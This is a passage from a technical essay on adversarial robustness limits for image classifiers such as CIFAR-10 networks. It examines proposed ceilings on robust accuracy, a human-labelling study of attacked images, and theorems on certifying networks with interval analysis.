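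Distance between classes is also a poor guide to how robust trained networks are. Bhagoji and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 classes were farther apart in the ℓ2 norm than those of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Yet training against attacks broke down at a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 and 4.8 on the other two. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compared variants of MNIST with equal distances between classes and found that trained networks were less robust on the smoothed version. Both results concern trained networks rather than the best possible classifier, but they suggest that the difficulty on CIFAR-10 isn't caused by images being too close together.

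### Why separated images can come from overlapping classes

The measurements are convincing evidence that the classes are separated in the data sets. But the upper bound on robust accuracy depends on the whole distribution, and separation within a sample is very weak evidence of separation across the distribution.

An extreme case of the problem is a dataset of 60,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10, with uniformly random colour values between 0 and 1 and labels chosen by coin flip. No classifier can score above 50% on new images of this kind, even without an attacker. But each image has 3,072 colour values, and random points in that many dimensions are almost always far apart. The chance that two images differ by at most 0.5 in every value is (3/4)³⁰⁷², or about 1 in 10³⁸⁴. All the images are therefore almost certain to be more than 0.5 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, which puts the ceiling computed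 from the sample at 100% up to a radius of 0.25, about eight times the usual 8/255.

Ceilings computed from a sample are also too high on average. The best classifier for the whole distribution has, on average, the same robust accuracy on a random sample as on the distribution, and the best classifier for that sample does at least as well on it. A ceiling well below 100% on a large sample would therefore be evidence of a limit, but a ceiling of 100% can occur whether or not there is one.

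Pydi and Jog acknowledge this and try a partial remedy. They replace each image with a Gaussian cloud centred on it, as if the unseen images resembled noisy copies of the known ones, and compute a bound for the clouds. For their two CIFAR-10 classes at an ℓ2 radius of 3, the ceiling falls from 100% to at most 75% when the standard deviation of the cloud is half the mean distance between images of the two classes. With smaller clouds the bound is weaker. The result therefore depends on how much blur one assumes, and such heavy noise bears little resemblance to new photographs. (Zhang and Sun's figure of 67.49% also comes from spreading the data out, by convolution.)

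Another approach uses the geometry of high-dimensional distributions instead of samples. For a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 in every direction, if a region contains 1% of the probability, then at least 50% lies in the region or within an ℓ2 distance of 2.33 of it, whatever the number of dimensions. A classifier that is wrong on 1% of such inputs therefore has an error within 2.33 of at least half of all inputs. This distance is small in 3,072 dimensions, where a typical point lies about 55 from the centre. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) combines high-dimensional geometry with optimal transport to obtain explicit bounds on the best possible classifier.

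This is hard to turn into a number for CIFAR-10 because the strength of the effect depends on the distribution, and photographs don't follow a Gaussian one. Bhagoji and colleagues observe that bounds that start from a classifier's ordinary error don't apply if some classifier makes no ordinary errors. Dai and colleagues note that some of this work uses a different definition of robust error, so its bounds aren't comparable with theirs.

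### Can people still recognise the attacked images?

Human judgement offers some evidence about images outside the sample. If people see a deer after a small change to a photograph of a horse, then real photographs of deer may exist close to the horse photograph, even if none of them is in CIFAR-10.

People don't always agree on the labels for unaltered images either. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to make out. CIFAR-10H records this disagreement by collecting many people's labels for each test image. If the disagreement reflects real uncertainty, it lowers the maximum possible accuracy. For example, if 5% of images had a 60–40 split between two labels and the rest were certain, the best classifier would choose the more likely label and still be wrong on 40% of the split images, so neither ordinary nor robust accuracy could exceed 98%. Some disagreement comes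 from haste or carelessness, however, and that part doesn't limit a classifier's accuracy.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested people on attacked images. They ran AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255 on their record-setting network, which classified 73.71% of the 10,000 attacked test images correctly. Three people then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network had misclassified, followed by the original versions. The average human score was 90.46%, assuming that people would label the other 7,371 correctly.

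Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the 2,629 attacked images as invalid, meaning that they no longer showed their original class clearly enough. To count as valid, an image needed a correct label from two of four raters (the three people and GPT-4) or from one person with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, which the researchers call deceptive, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. In the rest, no object was clear. Without the 727 images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

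The attack accounts for only about six of the missing 10 points. The average human score on the 2,629 attacked images works out at about 64%. Bartoldson and colleagues report that this was 25% lower than on the originals, which puts the score on the originals at 85% to 89%, depending on whether the drop is relative or in percentage points. People therefore disagreed with the official label on roughly 300 to 400 of these images before the attack.

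The study tested only three people, all members of the research team. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so one designed to fool people might lower their scores further. However, an earlier experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, which Bartoldson and colleagues cite, also found that small ℓ2 changes can mislead people about high-resolution ImageNet photographs.

Even so, 90.46% is a human score, not a ceiling for classifiers. If an attacked horse looks like nothing in particular, a classifier can safely answer "horse" there unless a real image of another class can also reach the same point, which would be a true conflict. A network might also use traces of the horse that people can't see. The deceptive images are the best candidates for true conflicts. There are about 284 of them, just under 3% of the test set, so if they all marked true conflicts, they would lower the ceiling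 by at most about three points. The true loss could be larger, because the attack was designed to find the network's mistakes and may have missed deceptive changes to other images.

### The predicted plateau at 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues reached a similar number by a different route. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, always training against attacks, and fitted a formula to the resulting losses:

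L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. The fit also included the quality of the generated images, so Bartoldson and colleagues could estimate E for images statistically indistinguishable from real ones. That remaining loss corresponds to about 90% accuracy under attack.

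The formula predicted the losses on two sets of generated images that they had left out of the fit, and it helped them choose the settings for their record network, so it is a useful guide for networks near the range they tested. But the plateau is 16 points above the best network they trained, and extrapolating that far can change the result considerably. Two versions of the formula gave 0.48 and 0.52 for the fitted constant E.

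E includes any true conflicts in the data, but also any losses from the architecture and training method that more weights and more data cannot remove. Another architecture could therefore have a different plateau. Bartoldson and colleagues say that others should test the scaling behaviour on more data sets and network types.

They treat the match between the plateau and the human score as support for both. The match may reflect a limit set by the data, but it could also be a coincidence, because the two numbers measure different things. The human score includes disagreement over unaltered images and depends on an assumption about 7,371 images that nobody relabelled, while the plateau depends on one family of networks.

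The ceiling is at least as high at smaller radii, since every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255. Even if the ceiling at 8/255 were exactly 90%, it would account for only 10 of the 58 points between the certified record of about 42% and a perfect score.

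## Is the 67.49% bound for CIFAR-10 a real limit?

The 67.49% bound is probably not a real limit. Zhang and Sun calculated it as the highest certified robust accuracy that any classifier could reach on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. However, their formula gives values that are too low on simple examples with known answers. For CIFAR-10, it also requires the probability density of photographs, which nobody can estimate reliably from 50,000 images. Certificates from another 2024 paper probably exceed the bound already.

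### Spreading labels over neighbourhoods

Zhang and Sun describe robustness as spreading each input's label over its whole perturbation ball. Most points lie in the balls of many inputs, so they receive the labels of all those inputs, with more weight given to likelier inputs.

Spreading every label creates a new distribution, D′. An example from D′ is a labelled input from the original distribution D, moved to a random point in its ball, with its label unchanged. D′ is the convolution of D with the uniform distribution on the ball, so it is a blurred copy of D. According to Theorem 1 of the paper, optimising for certified robustness fits a classifier to D′ instead of D.

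By Theorem 2, this blurring cannot lower the Bayes error. When inputs from different places are moved to the same point, a classifier must give them all the same label, though it could have labeled them differently before. The proof uses the fact that the maximum of several averages is never larger than the average of the maxima.

In the earlier example of inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the Bayes error is zero before blurring. At ε = 0.1, blurring moves some positive inputs below zero and some negative ones above it, which raises the Bayes error to 2.5%. The attacker causes a higher error rate, 10%, because a deliberate move crosses the boundary more often than a random one.

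Zhang and Sun therefore subtract more than the Bayes error of D′. They give every point its most likely label under D′, which divides the space into regions, and count everything within ε of a border between regions as lost. Farther from the borders, they subtract only the Bayes error that remains. In words, their Equation 27 gives

bound = 1 − (probability under D′ of being within ε of a border) − (Bayes error of D′ everywhere else).

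In the example, 10% of the probability lies within 0.1 of zero, and all labels farther out are certain. The 90% bound is exactly right.

### The four experiments

Zhang and Sun applied Equation 27 to two synthetic data sets, Moons and Chan, and to two sets of images. Moons and Chan have two classes and two measurements per input. An exact formula describes the distribution of Moons. They estimated the other three distributions with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around each known example and adds up the bumps.

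They then trained networks with SABR and compared the certified scores with the bounds. The last column uses a stricter definition of robustness.

| Data set | Measurements per input | ℓ∞ radius | Bound from Equation 27 (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Accuracy under stricter definition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 2 | 0.15 | 85.72 | 84.24 | almost 0 |
| Chan | 2 | 0.15 | under 40 | 32.35 | almost 0 |
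| FashionMNIST | 784 | 0.1 | about 75 | 73.78 | 41.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2/255 | 67.49 | 60.12 | 54.26 |

Every certified score is below its bound. For CIFAR-10, the best published score at the time (62.84%) and the current record (about 65%) are also below the bound. When Zhang and Sun increased the radius, the bounds and the scores both fell. They write on their project page that the added class overlap "creates a hard ceiling on certified performance".

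Scores below a proposed upper bound are weak evidence for it, because a network can easily score below the bound even if the true limit is higher.

The Chan figures also look wrong. The two classes are equally common, so a classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% robust accuracy at any radius, which is higher than both the network's score and the bound. The 32.35% may be a misprint, so this row is not a reliable reason to reject the formula.

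### The stricter definition

The stricter definition keeps the usual requirement and also requires the label of x to be correct for every neighbour. Zhang and Sun argue for this definition because an adversarial example is an input that the classifier gets wrong, so giving the label of x to a neighbour from another class is a mistake. They note that researchers use the looser definition because a neighbour's true label is often unknown.

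By Theorem 3, an input with an uncertain label then counts as a complete loss. In the earlier example where 5% of images have a 60–40 split between two labels, the lowest possible error rises from 2% to at least 5%. With K classes, this error is at least K/(K − 1) times the Bayes error, so for two classes it is at least double. An input whose own label is certain is also lost if it has a neighbour with an uncertain label.

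This explains the collapse on Moons. The Moons classes include Gaussian noise, so either class can produce any input, and every label is at least slightly uncertain. Zhang and Sun measured strict accuracy by drawing many neighbours and checking the classifier's answer on each. They show that if even one neighbour has an uncertain label, the chance of being right on every draw approaches zero as the number of draws grows. The score therefore depends on the number of draws as well as the classifier.

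Under the same definition, robust accuracy on the two bell curves from the previous section would be zero even without an attacker. Zhang and Sun suggest that such large drops may justify rethinking what robustness should require. The 67.49% bound uses the usual, looser definition, so any error in it must have another cause.

### Where the proof loses the worst case

The gap is in the proof of Theorem 1. For each input, Zhang and Sun calculate the share of neighbours that receive the right label and round it down to a whole number, so 100% stays at 1 but 99.9% becomes 0. This rounding is essential because it turns an average over neighbours into a worst-case requirement.

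They then conclude from the convolution in the expression that the target of training is D′. That step would be valid without the rounding, but rounding down before averaging can give a different result from averaging first. For two inputs with shares of 100% and 50%, rounding down first gives 1 and 0, which average to one half. Averaging first gives 75%, which rounds down to 0.

What remains true is an inequality. Without the rounding, the expression is the classifier's accuracy when every input moves at random, in other words its accuracy on D′. Since rounding down never increases a number,

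robust accuracy ≤ accuracy on D′ ≤ 1 − Bayes error of D′.

Subtracting the Bayes error of the blurred data from 100% gives a valid but loose upper bound. Zhang and Sun found that blurring raised the Bayes error of Moons from 8.54% to 9.24%, which gives a bound of 90.76%. For Chan, the error rose from 5.39% to 9.66%, which gives 90.34%. Equation 27 gives lower values, such as 85.72% for Moons, because it also subtracts the share of inputs near a border. The paper explains that subtraction in words but does not prove that the result is still an upper bound.

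### Testing the formula on two bell curves

The bell curves are a good test of Equation 27 because their best robust accuracy has an exact formula. Zhang and Sun do not include this check. The classes are centred at +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and ε is 0.5.

By symmetry, the border in D′ is at zero. Equation 27 therefore discards everything between −0.5 and 0.5, and the bound is the probability that a positive input lies above 0.5 after a random move. If the move is u, this probability is Φ(1 + 2u). As u runs from −0.5 to 0.5, the value in brackets runs evenly from 0 to 2, so the average is

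½ ∫₀² Φ(t) dt = 80.5%.

But a plain threshold at zero has a robust accuracy of Φ(1), or 84.1%. An ordinary classifier therefore beats the supposed upper bound by almost four points. The same calculation at other radii gives:

| Radius ε | Equation 27 | Best robust accuracy | 1 − Bayes error of D′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 92.5% | 93.3% | 97.3% |
| 0.5 | 80.5% | 84.1% | 95.9% |
| 0.75 | 64.2% | 69.1% | 93.4% |
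| 1.5 | 33.5% | 50% | 81.9% |

At a radius of 1.5, even a classifier that always answers "positive" beats Equation 27.

The formula's result is too low because it includes the perturbation twice. The formula moves each input at random by up to ε, then discards the input if it is within ε of the border. It can therefore discard an input that started up to 2ε from the border, although the attacker can move that input by only ε. The formula gave the right answer in the evenly spread example because the random moves there carry exactly as many inputs into the border strip as out of it.

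Equation 27 is a lower bound on the best robust accuracy when every input has some chance of occurring, however small, as with bell curves. It then gives the robust accuracy of the best classifier for D′ on the randomly moved inputs. Moving all the inputs by the same amount has the same effect as shifting the classifier the other way, so this accuracy is an average over shifted copies of the classifier, each tested on the original inputs. No shifted copy can do better on those inputs than the best robust classifier, so the average can't either.

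Moons is such a case because of its Gaussian noise. If the numerical integration is accurate, some classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 85.72% on Moons. That classifier would beat the network by at least, rather than at most, the 1.5-point gap between the network and the bound.

### Allowing a few bad neighbours

A companion paper, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024), presents the same formula as the exact minimum error over all classifiers, but the bell curves are a counterexample. The paper uses the formula to study probabilistic robustness, a weaker requirement that allows a share κ of an input's neighbours to receive a different label.

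Zhang and Sun argue that the best classifier for this purpose gives each input the most common label among the predictions for its neighbours. They tested this by having networks vote over 100 random neighbours, and the vote raised probabilistic robust accuracy in all 12 comparisons. They also derive a link to ordinary robustness. For the best classifier, an input that is probabilistically robust at an ℓ∞ radius of ε is fully robust at the smaller radius

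ε × (1 − (2κ)^(1/n)),

where n is the number of measurements. With κ = 10% and two measurements, the smaller radius is 55% of ε. With the 3,072 measurements of CIFAR-10, it is only 0.05% of ε, or about 0.001/255 when ε is 2/255.

Counting the perturbation twice has little effect at such a tiny radius, and the resulting upper bound is close to the best ordinary accuracy. The best network in their experiments had a probabilistic robust accuracy of 90.77% on CIFAR-10, far above any certified score at 2/255. But this guarantee is almost useless in 3,072 dimensions, because a network can correctly label 90% of the points around every image and still have an adversarial example close to each one.

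### Estimating a density in 3,072 dimensions

Even a correct formula would need a good estimate of the distribution. Zhang and Sun acknowledge that the class probabilities can be hard to obtain and suggest density estimation. That method works well when each input has two values, but very badly for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072.

In the standard theory of kernel density estimation for smooth densities, the squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(d+4)), where n here is the number of examples and d is the number of measurements. Doubling the data reduces the squared error by 37% when d is 2 and by 0.09% when d is 3,072. Photographs occupy a small part of the space of possible images, which may help somewhat, but CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class.

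The bound depends heavily on the width of the bumps, known as the bandwidth. With very narrow bumps, the estimated classes are as well separated as the images themselves, and Equation 27 gives almost 100% at 2/255. With very wide bumps, the classes merge and the bound falls to the level of guessing or below. Changing the bandwidth can therefore produce almost any number in between. Pydi and Jog's ceiling for cats and dogs depended on the size of their Gaussian clouds in the same way.

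Zhang and Sun do not state the bandwidth they used for CIFAR-10, or how they integrated over its 3,072 dimensions. The tools they list include numerical routines for double integrals and a grid-based convolution method. Both suit two-dimensional data, but a grid for CIFAR-10 with only two points per coordinate would need about 10⁹²⁵ points.

The paper also compares its bounds with the Bayes errors of the unblurred distributions. It estimates these errors at 3.1% to 5.2% for the two image sets and reports that the robustness error is at least six times higher. But it estimates the original Bayes errors with a different method, based on label uncertainty instead of a density estimate. Some of the sixfold increase may therefore come from the change of method rather than from the robustness requirement.

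If the bumps were Gaussian, as is usual, the estimated density would be positive everywhere. The 67.49% would then be a lower bound on the best robust accuracy for the estimated distribution. How that distribution relates to real photographs would still be unknown.

### Certificates that probably exceed the bound

Published certificates can be used to test the 67.49% bound without a density estimate. The largest change allowed at ℓ∞ 2/255 has a Euclidean length of about 111/255, or 0.435, so the ℓ∞ ball fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. Any classifier certified at that ℓ2 radius is therefore also robust at ℓ∞ 2/255.

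*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) certified 70.7% of CIFAR-10 images at this same ℓ2 radius. Its classifier uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images of a given class. To classify an image, the method adds noise, tries to remove it once for each possible class, and chooses the class that gives the best reconstruction.

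The certificates come from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority vote. If the correct class wins a share p of the votes, the certified ℓ2 radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.25, one of the noise levels in the experiments, a radius of 0.5 requires p to be at least 97.7%, and a radius of 0.435 requires about 95.9%.

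Nobody can compute p exactly, so Chen and colleagues estimated a cautious lower limit from 10,000 noisy copies of each image. Each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which researchers usually set at 0.1%. At that rate, the expected number of false certificates among the images they tested is less than one. Baseline methods use ten times as many copies, which allows larger certified radii for a given classifier, so the 70.7% may understate this classifier's robustness.

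The small number of images is a bigger weakness. Certifying one image took about a billion network evaluations, and Chen and colleagues tested only 512 images. They certified 362, about 16 more than a rate of 67.49% would give. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 75%, which just includes the bound, so the result at a radius of 0.5 is suggestive but not conclusive on its own.

However, the comparison needs a radius of only 0.435. Chen and colleagues certified 82.2% of the images at radius 0.25 and 70.7% at 0.5. They don't report the score at 0.435, but it must be at least 70.7%, and linear interpolation gives about 74%. A score of 74% would be three standard errors above the bound, which would rarely happen by chance.

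Zhang and Sun derive their limit from the data alone and claim that it holds for every classifier. It should therefore apply here too, even though these certificates are statistical and the scores in the original comparison came from deterministic verifiers. A majority vote over noisy copies is still a classifier, even if one can only estimate its votes. Zhang and Sun also say that any extra training data must count as part of the distribution, but this exception doesn't apply because the diffusion model used no additional data.

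De Palma's teacher network scored 73.26% under attack at ℓ∞ 2/255, which also suggests that the 67.49% bound is not a real limit but does not prove it. Certifying all 10,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 would be a much better test, because it would reduce the standard error from two percentage points to less than half a point. It would also take a lot of computation, at a billion evaluations per image.

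## Can interval analysis certify every robust classifier?

Interval analysis cannot certify every robust network. However, for any classifier and any fixed ℓ∞ radius, there is a ReLU network that interval analysis can certify on almost all the inputs where the classifier is robustly correct. Interval analysis therefore does not itself limit certified accuracy, provided the network can be as large as needed.

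In 2019, Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that any continuous function can be approximated by a network that interval analysis handles almost perfectly. Two years later, the same three researchers proved that no ReLU network allows interval analysis to fully certify three points on a line. The two theorems can both hold because their guarantees about the radius differ.

### A certifiable network for every continuous function

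Baader and colleagues proved the positive theorem. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are close to the range of f on every box in the region. The lower bound is within δ of the minimum of f on the box, and the upper bound is within δ of the maximum.

A box can be a single point, so the theorem includes the classical result that neural networks can approximate any continuous function. The classical result guarantees only a network with nearly the right outputs, and the interval bounds of that network may be useless, like those of the five-neuron network in the first section.

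The proof builds the network from horizontal slices of f, each of height δ/2. The function f equals its minimum plus the sum of these slices. A slice contributes its full height where f lies above it and nothing where f lies below it.

Each slice needs its own small network. Baader and colleagues lay a grid over the inputs, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points. For every block of grid cells, of any size, on which f stays safely above the slice, they add a bump, which is a network that equals 1 on the block and falls to 0 before the next grid points. Each bump is the minimum of several ramps, one for each side of the block. The network for the slice sums its bumps and caps the total at 1.

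The cut-off keeps each slice's output between 0 and 1, even in the interval analysis, so an imprecise slice shifts the final bounds by at most δ/2. If f lies well above a slice throughout the box under analysis, one of the bumps covers the whole box, and interval analysis gives exactly 1 for that bump. The other bumps can only increase the total, which the cut-off brings back to 1. If f lies well below the slice throughout the box, every bump is exactly 0. Only the slices near the minimum or maximum of f on the box can lose precision. There are at most two of them at each end, so each bound is off by at most δ.

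For example, Baader and colleagues use five slices to approximate f(x) = −x³ + 3x between −2 and 2, with δ = 1.6. On the interval from −1 to 1, the range of f is [−2, 2], and the interval bounds for the network are [−2, 1.2]. The upper bound is below f's maximum because the network only approximates f. The bounds are still sound for the network, which is what a certificate has to cover.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to squashable activation functions. These either never decrease and level off at both ends, as the S-shaped sigmoid does, or can be combined with copies of themselves to form such a function. ReLU keeps rising on the right, but ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. Multiplying the input by a large number makes the rise almost vertical, and one can build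 bumps from such steps. Wang and colleagues conclude that a provably robust network exists for any classification task that has a robust solution, although they show that no efficient general method can construct it.

### Three points on a line

The negative theorem, by Mirman and colleagues, concerns the inputs −2, 0 and 2, labeled negative, positive and negative. No ReLU network of any size or shape lets interval analysis certify all three at every radius below 1, though a small network can come close.

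It uses a step, a function that rises from 0 to 2 and stays there:

S(t) = 2 − ReLU(2 − 10·ReLU(t)).

The inner ReLU keeps S at 0 while t is negative. S then climbs with a slope of 10 until t = 0.2, and from there the outer ReLU keeps it at 2. Adding a left step and subtracting a right one gives

f(x) = −1 + S(x + 1.1) − S(x − 0.9).

This function is −1 up to x = −1.1, rises to 1 at x = −0.9, stays at 1 until x = 0.9, then falls back to −1 by x = 1.1 and stays there. It crosses zero at x = −1 and x = 1, so it is robust at all three inputs for every radius below 1.

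Around the input 0 at ε = 0.9, x runs from −0.9 to 0.9. In the left step, t runs from 0.2 to 2, so 10·ReLU(t) lies in [2, 20] and 2 − 10·ReLU(t) lies in [−18, 0]. The outer ReLU maps that interval to 0, so the left step is 2. In the right step, t runs from −1.8 to 0, so the step is 0. The bounds on f are therefore [1, 1], with no slack.

The advantage of nesting one ReLU inside another is that it can shrink an interval 18 units wide to a single point inside the network. In their 2023 paper on convex relaxations, Baader and colleagues proved that interval bounds on a single step of this kind are exact for every input interval.

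At larger radii, both steps begin to vary within the same ball, and the bounds around 0 lose precision:

| Radius | True output range around 0 | Interval bounds | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | [1, 1] | [1, 1] | yes |
| 0.94 | [0.6, 1] | [0.2, 1] | yes |
| 0.95 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1] | no |
| 0.99 | [0.1, 1] | [−0.8, 1] | no |

The lower bound of 0 at radius 0.95 combines the left step's value at x = −0.95 with the right step's value at x = 0.95, and no single input produces both. Around −2 or 2, only one step varies, so the bounds are exact and interval analysis certifies both inputs at every radius below 1.

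As the steps get sharper, the radius at which interval analysis fails approaches 1 but never reaches it. If each step rises over a distance of 2w, still centred on −1 or 1, intervals certify the input 0 at every radius below 1 − w/2. This limit is 0.95 for w = 0.1, 0.995 for w = 0.01 and 0.9995 for w = 0.001. For w = 1, f equals 1 − |x| between −2 and 2, and intervals fail from radius 0.5, as they do for the two-neuron network in the first section.

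### Why no network closes the gap

Suppose some ReLU network let intervals certify all three inputs at every radius below 1. Its output would be negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right. ReLU networks are continuous, so the output at −1 would be zero. By the same reasoning, it would be zero at 1.

Mirman and colleagues prove that if two inputs have the same output, some smaller box strictly inside the box they span has interval bounds that contain that output. Here, some interval with both ends strictly between −1 and 1 has bounds that include zero. Enlarging an input interval never tightens the bounds, so the bounds around the input 0 must include zero at some radius below 1. The certificate fails at that radius, which contradicts the assumption.

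The step network shows the source of the problem. At x = −1, the left step is at 1 and the right step is at 0, so the output is −1 + 1 − 0 = 0. At x = 1, the left step is at 2 and the right step is at 1, so the output is −1 + 2 − 1 = 0. The pair halfway between these, 1.5 and 0.5, also gives 0. No input produces this halfway pair, but interval analysis computes a separate range for each step, so it includes the pair once the ranges are wide enough. This happens at radius 0.95, where the left step ranges over [1.5, 2] and the right step over [0, 0.5].

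Every addition in a network behaves like this, because if two pairs of numbers have the same sum, the pair halfway between them has that sum too. The halfway pair lies inside the box around the other two, so a slightly smaller box still contains it. Mirman and colleagues work backwards through the network and show that a slightly smaller input box is enough to produce that smaller box. A ReLU can also give two inputs the same output by setting both to zero, but it then sets everything between them to zero as well, so a smaller box again contains the shared output.

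The theorem proves that a gap exists but gives no minimum size for it. That is why the two results are compatible. The positive theorem implies that

for every radius below 1, there is a network that intervals certify at that radius.

The negative theorem rules out a stronger statement:

there is a network that intervals certify at every radius below 1.

Setting w = 0.01 is enough to certify the three inputs at radius 0.99, and w = 0.001 is enough at 0.999, but each choice leaves some radii closer to 1 uncovered.

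The positive theorem also shows how much precision a given radius requires. The function 1 − |x| has a minimum of 1 − ε on the ball of radius ε around 0, so an interval-certifiable approximation with an error below 1 − ε keeps the lower bound above zero. The permitted error approaches zero as ε approaches 1, but the error of any single network is fixed.

### Networks with one hidden layer

Mirman and colleagues also prove a limit at a fixed radius for networks with a single hidden layer. The inputs are 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels. At radius α, interval analysis can certify fewer than 2/α + 5 of these points for any such network, with 2/α rounded up to a whole number. That means fewer than 9 points at a radius of 0.5 and fewer than 25 at a radius of 0.1.

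The reason is that interval widths add up even when the weights have opposite signs. To alternate between −1 and 1 at points spaced 2 apart, the output has to keep reversing its slope, and each reversal needs more weight. A neuron that switches on as the input increases stays on for every larger input, so active weight accumulates in that direction. Neurons that switch on as the input decreases add active weight in the other direction. With enough points, the active weight at one end of the row is so large that the interval there is wider than the output's distance from zero.

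In a network of steps, the outer ReLU stops this accumulation. Adding a step in each gap extends the network to any number of alternating points. Every step is constant on the ball of radius 0.9 around each point, so intervals certify all the points at that radius.

The limit for one hidden layer also depends on a condition in the definitions. Mirman and colleagues require the network's output to be exactly 1 or −1 at the points themselves, although only the sign determines the label. If the output can grow, the limit disappears at small radii. For the points 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, consider

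f(x) = 1 − 2·ReLU(x) + 8·ReLU(x − 2) − 24·ReLU(x − 4) + 72·ReLU(x − 6) − …,

where each weight after the 8 is three times the one before, with alternating signs. The outputs at the points are 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on. The interval widths grow too, but the outputs keep pace with them. At a radius of 1/4, the interval bound nearest to zero is always at least 0.5 away from it on the correct side. Intervals therefore certify any number of points at that radius, whereas the theorem allows at most 12 when the outputs are fixed.

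Such a network isn't practical, since its output at the twenty-first point is about 3.5 billion. The theorem shows that, for outputs of ordinary size, having only one hidden layer is a serious handicap under interval analysis, although one layer is enough for ordinary robustness, as the recipe in the first section showed.

### From three points to a test set

The positive theorem implies that some ReLU network has 100% interval-certified accuracy on a finite test set if every pair of inputs from different classes is more than 2ε apart in the ℓ∞ norm.

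With two classes, the argument starts by drawing the ball of radius ε around every test input. Balls of different classes don't touch. Let d₊(x) be the distance from x to the nearest ball of the positive class and d₋(x) the distance to the nearest ball of the negative class. The function

f(x) = (d₋(x) − d₊(x)) / (d₋(x) + d₊(x))

is continuous, equals 1 on every positive ball and equals −1 on every negative ball. An ℓ∞ ball is a box, so the theorem applies to each one. With δ = 1/2, there is a network whose interval bounds stay above or equal to 1/2 on the positive balls and below or equal to −1/2 on the negative ones. Intervals certify every test input.

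For ten classes, one can use ten functions, each equal to 1 on the balls of its own class and 0 on all other balls. With δ = 1/4, the correct class scores at least 3/4 and every other class at most 1/4.

The measured distances suggest that CIFAR-10 images meet the condition at 8/255, with at most a handful of exceptions. So there should be a network with interval-certified accuracy close to 100% on this benchmark, where the record is about 42%. But like the nearest-neighbour classifier discussed earlier, this network has the correct labels built in. The theorem gives no method for finding it from training images, and the construction would be far too large to build for inputs with 3,072 values.

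Baader and colleagues describe another consequence of the theorem. If a network is robust on certain test images, a second network exists that has almost the same outputs and that intervals can certify on those images. For example, De Palma's teacher for ℓ∞ 2/255 withstands attacks on most test images but was certified on almost none of them. The theorem guarantees that some other network has nearly the same outputs as the teacher, and that intervals certify it on every test image where the teacher is truly robust. The teacher's low certified score therefore comes from how it computes its outputs.

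The argument also extends from a test set to a whole distribution. If a classifier is robustly correct on two inputs from different classes, the balls around them cannot overlap, but with infinitely many such inputs the balls may come arbitrarily close to touching. Leaving out a tiny share of the inputs restores a positive distance between the classes, and the construction with d₊ and d₋ then works as before. With large enough networks, interval-certified accuracy can therefore come arbitrarily close to the best robust accuracy.

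Sometimes the certified accuracy reaches that value exactly. In the earlier example with two bell curves, the best classifier is a threshold at zero, which the network f(x) = x implements. Interval analysis is exact for this network, so at ε = 0.5 the certified accuracy is 84.1%, the same as the best robust accuracy.

For ℓ∞ perturbations, then, the best accuracy that interval analysis can certify equals the best robust accuracy. Baader and colleagues note that one can handle other norms by covering the perturbation ball with boxes, which means running the analysis many times for each input. They add that the theorem also holds for more precise convex relaxations.

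### Floating-point networks

All of this assumes exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* proves a stronger theorem for floating-point networks than the one for real numbers.

The theorem covers any target function on inputs between −1 and 1, continuous or not. For each such function, some floating-point network matches the rounded version on every input, and the network's interval bounds on every box are exactly the minimum and maximum of the rounded function, with no error δ.

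This is possible because there are only finitely many floating-point numbers. In single precision, a common format, there are about two billion between −1 and 1. The three-point problem therefore has a largest radius below 1, roughly 1 − 0.00000006, and steps sharp enough for this radius also work for all the smaller ones. The impossibility proof does not apply to floating-point networks, because it requires the output to pass through zero at −1, and their output can jump from negative to positive between two neighbouring numbers.

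The proof still takes considerable work, because rounding breaks the constructions for real numbers. Baader and colleagues use a small network that finds the smaller of two numbers by adding and subtracting them. In floating-point arithmetic, this network gives a wrong answer if one number is 1 and the other is tiny, because adding the tiny number to 1 changes nothing. Wang and colleagues' construction multiplies by a number that may be too large for the computer to represent.

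The two settings also differ in which activation functions work. The floating-point theorem covers ReLU, sigmoid and most other common choices, as well as the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged. With real numbers, a network that uses the identity can only compute a linear function plus a constant. On a computer, rounding errors make that function nonlinear, and the proof uses those errors to construct the required function. An activation function that changes only beyond the largest floating-point number works in the real-valued theorem but not on a computer.

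If a floating-point classifier is robust at a fixed ℓ∞ radius on a set of inputs, there is a network that makes the same predictions on that set and that interval analysis can certify at the same radius. Over floating-point inputs, the best certifiable accuracy therefore equals the best robust accuracy.

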